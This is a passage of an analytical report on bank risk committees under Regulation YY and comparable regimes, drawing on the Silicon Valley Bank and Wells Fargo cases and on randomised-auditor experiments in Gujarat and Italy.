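The chief risk officer runs day-to-day risk management. The officer oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, monitors whether the businesses keep to them, and tests the controls. The job requires the same kind of experience as that of the committee's expert.

Under Regulation YY, the chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Suppose a bank limits its loans on office buildings to $10 billion. The head of lending wants to raise the limit to $12 billion and the chief executive agrees, but the chief risk officer thinks rising vacancies make this unwise. If the chief risk officer reported only to the chief executive, the chief executive could settle the disagreement alone. The regulation requires the chief risk officer to report emerging risks, and weaknesses in how the bank manages them, to the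 committee. The committee can then refuse to approve a looser policy or take the matter to the full board.

The arrangement depends on the chief risk officer being willing to displease a superior. The company must make sure that the officer's pay and other incentives are consistent with an objective assessment of its risks, which should rule out a bonus based mainly on loan growth. But the rule does not require the chief executive to get the committee's consent before firing the officer or cutting the risk department's budget.

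The chief risk officer also has a conflict of interest, because the job requires both reporting weaknesses in risk management and fixing them promptly. An honest report may therefore reveal the officer's own failures. The Institute of Internal Auditors would not regard someone in this position as fully independent of management.

### What Regulation YY leaves out

Most of the risk committee's members can be executives, including the chief executive, as long as an independent director chairs it. A stock exchange may require most of the board to be independent directors, but that does not determine who sits on this committee. Regulation YY's phrase "independent committee" is therefore a little misleading. It means that the committee is separate from the board's other committees, and its members may still work for the company.

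The committee can approve or reject a policy on lending, but the rule gives it no power to block individual business decisions, such as a loan or an acquisition. Its power to approve policies makes it stronger than the purely advisory bodies at nuclear plants. A board can give its committee more authority in the charter.

The rule also does not require anyone to tell the Fed when the board overrules the committee, or when the chief executive overrules the chief risk officer. Examiners might learn of such decisions from the minutes, but perhaps only months later. A duty to report them, like the one Braithwaite proposed, would be a small burden on a bank.

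### The OCC's standards and the British regime

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own "heightened standards" in 2014. These apply to the bank itself, whereas Regulation YY applies to its holding company. Under the OCC's guidelines, a bank writes down how much risk it is willing to take, and its directors should question management's proposals and oppose any that would exceed that amount.

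Sir David Walker, a former banker, recommended a separate risk committee for large British banks in a 2009 government-commissioned review, at about the same time as Congress took up the idea. He also wanted chief risk officers to be able to report to the committee, and boards to approve any decision to remove those officers. British regulators later made the committee's chair personally accountable.

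| | Federal Reserve | OCC | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be independent | The committee's chair | At least two of the bank's directors | All committee members must be non-executives |
| Protection for the chief risk officer | Reports to the committee and the chief executive; incentives must allow objectivity | The board or its risk committee approves appointment, removal and pay | The board must approve removal |
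| The chair's accountability to the regulator | No special personal duty | No special personal duty | Needs the regulator's approval before starting; the regulator can fine or ban the chair |

The OCC protects the chief risk officer better than the Fed does, because control over hiring and pay matters more than a formal reporting line. The British rule is stricter about committee membership, though a non-executive may still have other ties to the bank.

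Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, the chair of a bank's risk committee holds a named responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in the chair's area of responsibility, the regulator can act against the chair personally. To do so, it must prove that the chair did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. An honest mistake alone is not enough for the regulator to act, and a chair who asked hard questions and kept notes should have a good defence.

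Regulators can hold individuals personally liable but seldom do. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a botched computer migration. That executive directly controlled the project, and it would be harder to show what a part-time committee chair should have done differently. Personal liability could also deter capable people from becoming chairs, or make those who accept the job care more about their paper trail than about the bank. In July 2025 the British government began consulting on ways to lighten the regime, including requiring advance approval for fewer roles.

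### Moves to raise the thresholds in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have been trying to exempt more banks. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* counts organisations instead and reports a drop from 31 to five. Its figures are presumably lower because some companies own more than one of the banks.

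The OCC wanted to reduce the burden on smaller banks and focus on those that could do the most damage. Under the proposal, most large institutions could choose the risk governance framework that suited them best, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026). The OCC (2026) had not listed the change among the year's final rules on its website by early September, but it had already rescinded separate guidelines on how large banks should plan their recovery from a crisis.

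The Fed is reviewing its thresholds too. Banking Dive reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested adjusting them in line with nominal GDP, which reflects both inflation and economic growth. PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares to Lift Thresholds That Trigger Stricter Bank Oversight* (2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters report that the Fed planned to raise the thresholds for stricter oversight of big banks. According to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), an account of the same report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, the threshold for some requirements would likely rise from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and the threshold for the top tier from $700 billion to about $960 billion.

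Banks complain that crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year. They also argue that fixed thresholds apply to more of them every year even if they have not become riskier. This argument is fair when banks grow only through inflation, but it is less convincing when the growth is real, because a bank that grows with the economy also has more depositors to harm.

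EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed was drafting a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years. It is unclear whether the proposal will include the $50 billion threshold for risk committees. If that threshold rose in the same proportion as the top tier, it would be about $69 billion. But Congress wrote the $50 billion figure into section 165(h), so the Fed could not exempt listed companies above it unless Congress changed the law.

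A less publicized change in bank examinations may matter more for how well committees work. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to process and documentation. Examiners probably did spend too much time on paperwork, but the first signs of a weak risk committee are process problems, such as late reports or minutes that record no questions, and the financial losses come later. The new standards do not bind the Fed's examiners, who supervise the holding companies.

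### Did banks with stronger risk management lose less?

The best-known study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. For a 2010 version, they collected information by hand on 74 of the largest listed American bank holding companies and built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

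Companies that scored well in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities when the crisis began. In 2007 and 2008, they had a smaller share of bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses on their shares. The final version of the paper, published in 2013, covered 1995 to 2010 and found that companies with a high score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits the next year.

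The index combines several features, so the study cannot show how much the committee itself contributed. A well-paid chief risk officer may have mattered more than how often the committee met, and Regulation YY does not set the officer's rank or pay.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly not associated with better results and were sometimes associated with worse ones. The study supports having the risk officer report to the board. It provides less support for the Fed's double reporting line, to both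 the board and the chief executive, because an officer who also reports to the chief executive is still partly in the same position as officers at the banks that did worse.

### Telling cause from selection

Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and avoid bad loans. If so, a strong risk department is a sign of caution, and requiring a reckless bank to have one might change very little. Banks that take more risk also have more need of a committee, which can make committees look less effective than they are.

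In *This Time Is the Same* (2012), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found that banks that did badly in the financial crisis of 1998 also tended to do badly in the next one, even if they had changed their chief executive. Something lasting about these banks, such as their business model or culture, seems to have made them fragile. Ellul and Yerramilli removed the effect of any unchanging trait by comparing each company with itself over time. This method does not remove the effect of a new chief executive who takes fewer risks and strengthens the risk department in the same year.

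The Dodd-Frank Act offered a better test because it forced some banks to create risk committees that others already had. Suppose share price volatility fell from 30% to 25% at banks that had to create a committee, and from 28% to 23% at banks that already had one. Both fell by five points, so the new committees would appear to have made no difference. Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019) and found no evidence that requiring banks to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer made them less risky.

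This is stronger evidence about the legal requirement than the studies of the crisis, but it has limits. The act also introduced stress tests and other rules at about the same time. The years after it were fairly calm, whereas a risk committee should be useful in a crisis. Some banks may also have created a committee only on paper, which would be a failure of the rule but not evidence that a serious committee is useless. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, and Wells Fargo offer more detailed evidence of how committees behave.

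In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), Stulz, James Tompkins and colleagues also found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average, but they explain this differently. In their theory, a committee helps the board keep risk at the level the board wants, so they argue that nobody should expect it to reduce risk on average. If directors think the bank is taking too little risk, a good committee may help it take more.

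### Do the directors serve shareholders or the public?

The right level of risk for a bank's shareholders may be much too high for everyone else. For example, a bank might have $100 billion in assets, funded by $92 billion of debt and $8 billion from shareholders. If it makes a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $20 billion, it loses $5 billion on average. But shareholders cannot lose more than their $8 billion, so they gain $1 billion on average. If the bet fails, the other $12 billion of the loss falls on depositors, other lenders or the deposit insurance fund. A risk committee that worked only for shareholders might therefore approve the bet even if it understood it perfectly.

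Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts generally require directors to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Even shareholders find it hard to hold directors liable for taking too much risk. After Citigroup's losses on mortgages, some shareholders sued its directors for ignoring warning signs. A Delaware judge dismissed those claims in 2009, reasoning that the duty to watch for wrongdoing does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Section 165(h), which is meant to protect financial stability, did not change these rules. It gives committee members no legal duty to the public, so a family that lost its home in a recession could not sue them for neglecting one.

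Several scholars and officials have wanted to change the duties of bank directors. Jonathan Macey and Maureen O'Hara argued in *The Corporate Governance of Banks* (2003) that directors should owe duties to creditors as well as shareholders. In a 2014 speech, Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, suggested considering whether directors' duties should reflect the aims of regulation. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon point out in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) that most investors own shares in many companies, all of which suffer if a big bank brings down the economy. Directors who push up their bank's share price by taking large risks can therefore harm its own shareholders. Armour and Gordon would make it easier to hold such directors liable.

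The main objection is that directors who answer to two groups can justify almost any decision by citing the interests of one or the other. A committee also has no good way to measure how much its own bank adds to the risk of a national crisis. Regulators can see all the banks, and they can make shareholders bear more of the losses by requiring more capital. If the bank in the example had $20 billion of shareholders' money, the bet would cost shareholders $5 billion on average, and a committee that served only shareholders would turn it down.

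Requiring banks to hold more capital is probably the more reliable remedy for risks that regulators can measure. It works less well for risks that only insiders understand, which are the main reason for having an oversight body inside the firm. A narrow duty to tell the regulator about serious risks that the board has decided to accept would avoid most of the problem of divided loyalties, because directors could otherwise continue to serve shareholders.

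## Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo: risk committees that fell short

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, had the risk committee that the rules required. According to Legal Dive, the committee more than doubled its meetings to 18 in the year before the failure, when the legal minimum was four. In 2018, the Fed barred Wells Fargo, where employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for, from growing until its board oversight improved.

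### Long-term bonds and depositors who could leave

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. As investors put large sums into start-ups, the start-ups deposited the money at SVB, whose parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank put much of the money into government bonds and mortgage securities. These were unlikely to default, but many would not mature for more than five years, while most depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

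Suppose a bank pays $100 for a bond that earns $1.50 a year for ten years and then returns the $100. If interest rates rise and new $100 bonds earn $4 a year, the old bond is worth about $80. The bank will still get its $100 back if it can wait ten years, though it may have to pay depositors more than the bond earns in the meantime. But if depositors want their money now, the bank must sell the bond for about $80. If it bought the bond with $93 from depositors and $7 from shareholders, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is about $13 short of what it owes depositors.

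SVB was in much the same position by the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that interest rates rose from 0.25% in March to 4.5% in December. The bank's unrealised losses on its securities grew from about $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion over the year. Of these, $15.2 billion were on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, and accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its reported capital of $15.5 billion.

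On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise new capital. More than 94% of SVB's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March, and by May the estimated cost to the federal deposit insurance fund was $16.1 billion.

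### What the committee knew

SVB measured its interest-rate risk by estimating how a change in rates would affect both its interest income over the next year and the long-term value of everything it owned and owed. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept used only the income measure, and only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point.

SVB exceeded its own limits for the long-term measure on and off from 2017. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure, found that reports of the breaches went to the risk committee, but found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

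| Warning | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the long-term interest-rate limit, from 2017 | The risk committee | Management changed the model's assumptions in April 2022 |
| Six weaknesses in planning for a shortage of cash, November 2021 | The company, from its supervisors | It built a new stress test, which it then repeatedly failed |
| Failed stress tests, from July 2022 | Management; its reports to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November | Management tried to raise more funding and loosened the test's assumptions |
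| Poor oversight by the board, May 2022 | The whole board, from supervisors | The company hired new risk officers and listed gaps in its programme |

The full board can fairly say that management kept some of the cash problem from it until late 2022. The committee has a weaker excuse for the interest rate risk, because it knew that the bank was breaking a limit designed to catch it. The committee could have told the other directors or insisted that the bank sell bonds or buy protection.

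The committee may not have known everything it needed to. The fullest criticism comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023), in a confidential letter to SVB's directors dated 31 May 2022, which the Fed published after the bank failed. The San Francisco Fed called the reports to the committee limited and inconsistent, and said the bank's risk reporting didn't explain why the bank should or shouldn't accept a risk. But it also blamed the directors for not pressing management for better information.

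SVB's risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other executives present, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the officer's performance. Regulation YY gave the chief risk officer a reporting line to the committee, but the committee made little use of it. The supervisors also wrote that the board lacked members with experience managing risk at large financial firms. The regulation requires at least one such person on the committee, though the supervisors' letter did not cite a breach.

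Executives had little financial reason to volunteer bad news. Through 2022, their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is suing former officers and directors of Silicon Valley Bank in a $1.7 billion case. According to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, the agency alleges that they knew or should have known about the danger. The FDIC also objects to a dividend that the bank paid its parent company. The two companies had identical boards, so every director of the bank also had the parent's interests to consider.

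A judge allowed the case to proceed in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). Four months later, another judge ruled that the court could hold the officers to an ordinary negligence standard, while California law gives directors more protection (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield*, 2026). Members of the risk committee may therefore be harder to hold liable than the executives they were supposed to oversee.

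### Eight months without a chief risk officer

SVB's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on 29 April 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). She moved to a transitional role that included helping to find her replacement, and the bank did not fill her old post until December. Until then, a group of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department.

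The vacancy arose partly because both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience to do the job at such a large institution. Supervisors could have cited SVB for breaking Regulation YY, which requires a chief risk officer, but decided not to because the bank was looking for a qualified one. That was understandable, but a bank with mounting losses needed someone senior to question management during those months. The committee could have insisted on an experienced interim officer.

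A chief risk officer might not have changed the outcome, because SVB had bought most of its long-term bonds by the end of 2021. In March 2022, the bank began removing its hedges, the contracts that protected its income if interest rates rose, partly to take profits and partly because managers had become more worried about rates falling. It removed the last of them in July, three months into the vacancy. An experienced risk officer with the committee's support might have stopped that final removal.

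### Changing the model

In April 2022 SVB responded to the breaches of its long-term limit by changing its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. Long-lasting, cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, so they offset some of the loss on its bonds. The change made the bank look safer without removing any risk. The Fed's review found the assumption poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent and rates were rising quickly.

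The bank exceeded the limit again as rates kept rising and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest. The income model used for the board's own limit was also wrong. It predicted that higher rates would increase SVB's income, but by late 2022 that income was falling.

Managers made a similar change to the stress test for cash in October 2022. At the end of August the test had shown a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. New assumptions about loan commitments and payments during the day cut the test's estimate of the cash the bank needed by about $13 billion. Management's motives are unclear, and banks sometimes have good reasons to update a model. But a risk committee should be suspicious when managers change an assumption just after a breach and the change makes the breach smaller. The committee could require someone independent of those managers to approve any such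 change, and ask to see the results under the old assumptions too.

SVB had people who could have done this work. Its internal auditors reported errors in the data and poor control of the interest-rate models as early as December 2020, but the Federal Reserve concluded that they lacked the standing to get the problems fixed, much like the quality staff whom managers ignored at Davis-Besse in 1999. Outside consultants also compared SVB's risk management with the Fed's requirements in 2020 and helped carry out a plan to close the gaps, but the programme they designed did not work.

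### Was it mainly a failure of supervision?

Supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Twelve required immediate attention. About half of the findings on the Federal Reserve's list concern technology, data or outside suppliers, and only one, from November 2022, directly addresses the bank's interest-rate models.

The supervisors' conduct supports the objection that SVB was mainly a failure of supervision. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared their approach to management consulting and argued that examiners should focus on core financial risks. The supervisors had seen SVB break its interest-rate limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but raised their concerns only as advice or verbal observations. One examiner reviewed interest-rate risk and the bank's investments, sometimes along with other subjects,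 in two or three weeks. The supervisors considered a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023.

The Fed also had warnings from its own monitoring. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, SVB's parent failed a quarterly earnings screen from early 2022 and a quarterly liquidity screen from the end of that year. By then supervisors were already drafting an informal enforcement agreement. They spent more than seven months on it and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

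People still disagree about why the Fed was slow. Its 2023 review put some of the blame on the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 banking law. The review calculated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The Fed has since hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to look again. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that in its initial findings, from September 2026, the firm blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and diffuse decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation.

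Neither account comes from a fully disinterested source. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* acknowledges that the agency's own staff conducted the 2023 review, quickly and with a limited scope. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators complained that Starling appears to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 deregulation. They also pointed out that Michelle Bowman, who hired the firm, had voted for that deregulation. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the initial findings assess three earlier government reviews. They therefore add little evidence so far.

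Bowman called SVB "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management", according to Schroeder in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*. That is more convincing than blaming supervision alone. The supervisors' mistakes made the failure more likely, but the bank's risk committee had learned of the interest-rate problem years before the supervisors issued a finding on it. A risk committee is most useful when the regulator is slow or focused on other matters.

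Supervisors also correctly identified the board's weaknesses in May 2022, more than nine months before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They gave the board until 31 August to produce a plan, but did nothing to limit the bank's risks in the meantime. The Fed's review suggests that they could have recommended an enforcement action that restricted those risks or required an independent review. The Fed had taken similar action against Wells Fargo four years earlier.

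### Wells Fargo's false accounts

For years, Wells Fargo set its branch staff aggressive targets for selling more products to existing customers. Many employees met them by opening accounts without customers' permission, and the bank later estimated that there might have been as many as 3.5 million. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to two federal agencies and the city of Los Angeles.

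Managers told Wells Fargo's risk committee in May 2015 that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over sales practices, according to an investigation by its independent directors published in April 2017. The true number over about five years was around 5,300, which the directors learned only from the 2016 settlement. Managers had clearly misled them about the scale, but 230 dismissals for similar misconduct should have led the committee to ask how many there had been in other years and what the sales targets had to do with them.

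### The 2018 order

The Fed acted on 2 February 2018, Janet Yellen's last business day as chair (Wieczner, 2018, *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*). Its order barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets according to Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018). The bank could continue all its existing business. According to Bank Director's *Fed Raises Red Flag in Wells Action*, regulators typically limited growth only at troubled institutions, whereas Wells Fargo was profitable.

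The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* describes how the Fed publicly reprimanded the former chair and the former lead independent director, and criticised the current board's past performance in a third letter.

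The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out these steps:

1. Within 60 days, the board had to submit a plan to improve its oversight, and the company had to submit another to improve its management of compliance and operational risks.
2. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had to accept both plans, and Wells Fargo had to put them into practice.
3. Outside experts would then review the improvements. The order gave a deadline of 30 September 2018.
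4. If the Fed was satisfied, it would confirm in writing that the company had met the conditions, and the cap would end.
5. Once the changes were part of the bank's normal operations, outside experts would carry out another review to judge whether they worked and would last.

Wells Fargo hired the experts, but it needed the San Francisco Fed to accept them and approve the scope of their work. The bank had 30 days after each review to submit the results, so it could see them before the regulator did. The order did not require anyone to publish the reviews, whereas Little Harbor presented its findings about Millstone at public meetings.

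The order originally left the decision on lifting the cap to the San Francisco Fed and a senior official in Washington. In May 2018, Jerome Powell, Yellen's successor, promised that the Fed's governors would vote on it. This made it harder for the bank to get the cap lifted through a quiet agreement with staff.

### Why the cap lasted until June 2025

Wells Fargo initially told investors to expect the first outside review by the end of September 2018. The deadline was unrealistic because it allowed less than eight months to rewrite the plans, get them approved, put them into practice and test the results across a company with more than 250,000 employees. The bank also made it harder to meet. A March 2020 report by House Financial Services Committee staff found that the board had let management repeatedly send regulators seriously deficient plans. Two directors, including the board's chair,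 resigned that month.

The chief executive, Timothy Sloan, left in 2019, and the bank replaced him with an outsider, Charles Scharf. Scharf reorganised the bank's risk controls and replaced many senior managers, but regulators kept finding problems. In 2022 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3.7 billion over mistreatment of customers with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. Some of the mistreatment had continued after the cap began. According to news reports in September 2024, the bank had sent the Fed the outside review required to lift the cap.

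The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 and ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026. By then Wells Fargo had completed both outside reviews and shown that its improvements were effective, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Keeping part of the order let the Fed check whether the reforms lasted once the bank could grow again. The NRC did the same when it kept Little Harbor at Millstone after the first restart. But nine months is a short test for a company whose problems had lasted many years.

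### What the cap cost

In February 2018 Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, but it soon lowered the estimate to less than $100 million. The bank was earning more than $20 billion a year, so its directors had little financial reason to hurry. The cost rose as competitors grew. Bloomberg estimated in August 2020 that the cap had reduced the bank's profits by about $4 billion. During the pandemic Wells Fargo had to turn away deposits from large companies.

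A comparison with Bank of America, whose assets grew by about 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, gives a rough idea of the later cost. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast, it would have had about $840 billion more in assets, and at its usual profit of around 1% of assets it would have earned another $8 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the scandal would have driven away some customers anyway and the bank would have given up its least profitable business first. But even half that amount is far more than the $185 million it paid in the 2016 settlement.

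The cap also had a downside for the public. In April 2020 the Fed loosened it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses, which shows how hard it can be to keep such a limit in place when customers need the bank.

### Would a growth limit have saved SVB?

SVB's board had to show supervisors that it was improving, but it could keep taking risks in the meantime. The Federal Reserve found that the company's documents seemed to focus on complying with rules and answering supervisors' findings instead of managing its risks. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could not grow until outside experts had reviewed the results of its reforms and the Fed had accepted them. This cap on growth gave its directors an incentive to fix problems, which fines had not done, and the incentive got stronger every year.

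The cap's contribution to Wells Fargo's improvement is harder to judge. The bank made poor progress in the first two years, when the cap cost it little, and improved under a new chief executive, as Millstone did. But the cap may have encouraged the board to choose an outsider and to support expensive changes. An improvement that takes seven years would be far too slow for a danger like SVB's, which became fatal within about a year.

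Capping SVB's growth in May 2022 would have done little good, because it already owned the bonds and its deposits were about to shrink. A cap would have been much more useful in April 2020, when examiners wrote that the bank's risk department was immature and lacked authority but still rated its management satisfactory. SVB's investments in securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion by the end of 2021, and a cap imposed in April 2020 would have prevented most of that increase.

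## How appointment, pay, access and authority compare across the cases

The firm under review pays for all seven arrangements in the table, and only one of the reviewers can refuse management anything. The arrangements differ more in who can reject the firm's choice of reviewer and in what happens when managers ignore the advice.

| Oversight body | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | What may it see? | What may it order? | To whom does it report? | What happens when managers overrule it? |
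|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear offsite committee (Constellation) | The chief nuclear officer picks the chair, who picks the rest | Company | Staff reports, audit results and its own audits | Nothing | Chief nuclear officer | Nobody has to be told |
| Millstone overseer (Little Harbor) | Company, with NRC approval | Company | The whole site and any worker | Nothing | Company and NRC at the same time | The company must answer each recommendation, and the NRC sees the answer |
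| Davis-Besse assessors | Company, after notice to the NRC | Company | Subjects set out in a plan sent to the NRC | Nothing | Company, which forwards the results | The NRC can compare the findings with the company's action plan |
| Clinical trial monitoring board | Usually the sponsor | Sponsor | Results for each treatment group | Nothing | Sponsor | The sponsor may have to tell the FDA if the advice concerned safety |
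| Independent review organization (Veloxis) | Company, unless the inspector general objects | Company | Records and staff needed for set reviews | Nothing | Company, which forwards the report | The inspector general can read the criticism and penalise a breach |
| Board risk committee (Fed rule) | The bank's board | Bank | The chief risk officer's reports and whatever else it requests | It can refuse to approve a risk policy | Full board | Nobody has to tell the Fed |
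| Wells Fargo reviewers | Bank, with the Fed's acceptance | Bank | The bank's reforms, within a scope the Fed approved | Nothing | Bank, which forwards the results | The growth cap stays until the Fed is satisfied |

### Who can reject the firm's choice

Regulators could reject the reviewer at Millstone, at Wells Fargo and under the drug companies' integrity agreements. Under the Davis-Besse order, the NRC had to be notified of the choice but could not veto it. No American regulator has to approve the members of an offsite committee, a monitoring board or a bank's risk committee.

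A regulator's veto keeps out reviewers who are unqualified or have obvious ties to the firm. But the regulator can only judge the candidates the firm proposes, and the firm has a strong incentive to propose the most lenient one who will pass. A veto also doesn't address the conflict of interest when a well-qualified reviewer hopes for more work from the same client. Millstone had a separate ban to deal with this, but the NRC later waived it.

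Several governments have gone further and taken the choice away from the audited party.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The pollution experiment by Duflo and colleagues covered all 473 plants subject to private audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and taking repeat readings together cut false reports of compliance by 80%.

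The researchers set the fee at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an honest audit and leave a small profit. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then repeated one in five of the auditors' readings without warning. An auditor who invented ten readings, each with a separate one-in-five chance of being repeated, would escape every check about 11% of the time. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

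The experiment tested these changes together, but two comparisons within it, neither randomised, suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy accounted for much of the effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants still under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too. None of the seven arrangements in the table pays its reviewers for accuracy.

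Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment and repeat readings are both necessary. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% drop. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cut their pollution had been far above the limit.

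This pattern probably arose because honest reports made a difference where plants risked serious penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

The researchers very tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years and warned that auditors and checkers might eventually collude.

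### What governments did with the idea

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But 3ie, a funder of the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state had still not introduced on-site repeat readings by 2019. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have been the obstacle. Leaving out repeat readings was a serious omission because they expose false ones. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's system but made no changes.

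India has since adopted national rules on environmental audits. The rules date to 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

Italy provides a much larger test. Its towns used to choose their own budget auditors. From the end of 2012, as each auditor's three-year term ended, officials drew the next one by lot from a regional list. Terms ended at different times, so economists could compare towns that had switched with those that had not yet.

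Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the lottery broke up some close ties between auditors and the towns they audited. Before the lottery, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% were reappointed for a second term; afterwards, both figures were around 1% or lower. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. These effects came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

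Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They concluded that the new auditors were making towns disclose problems that the previous auditors had hidden. In central and southern Italy, the digits in town accounts also looked less like invented numbers after the reform.

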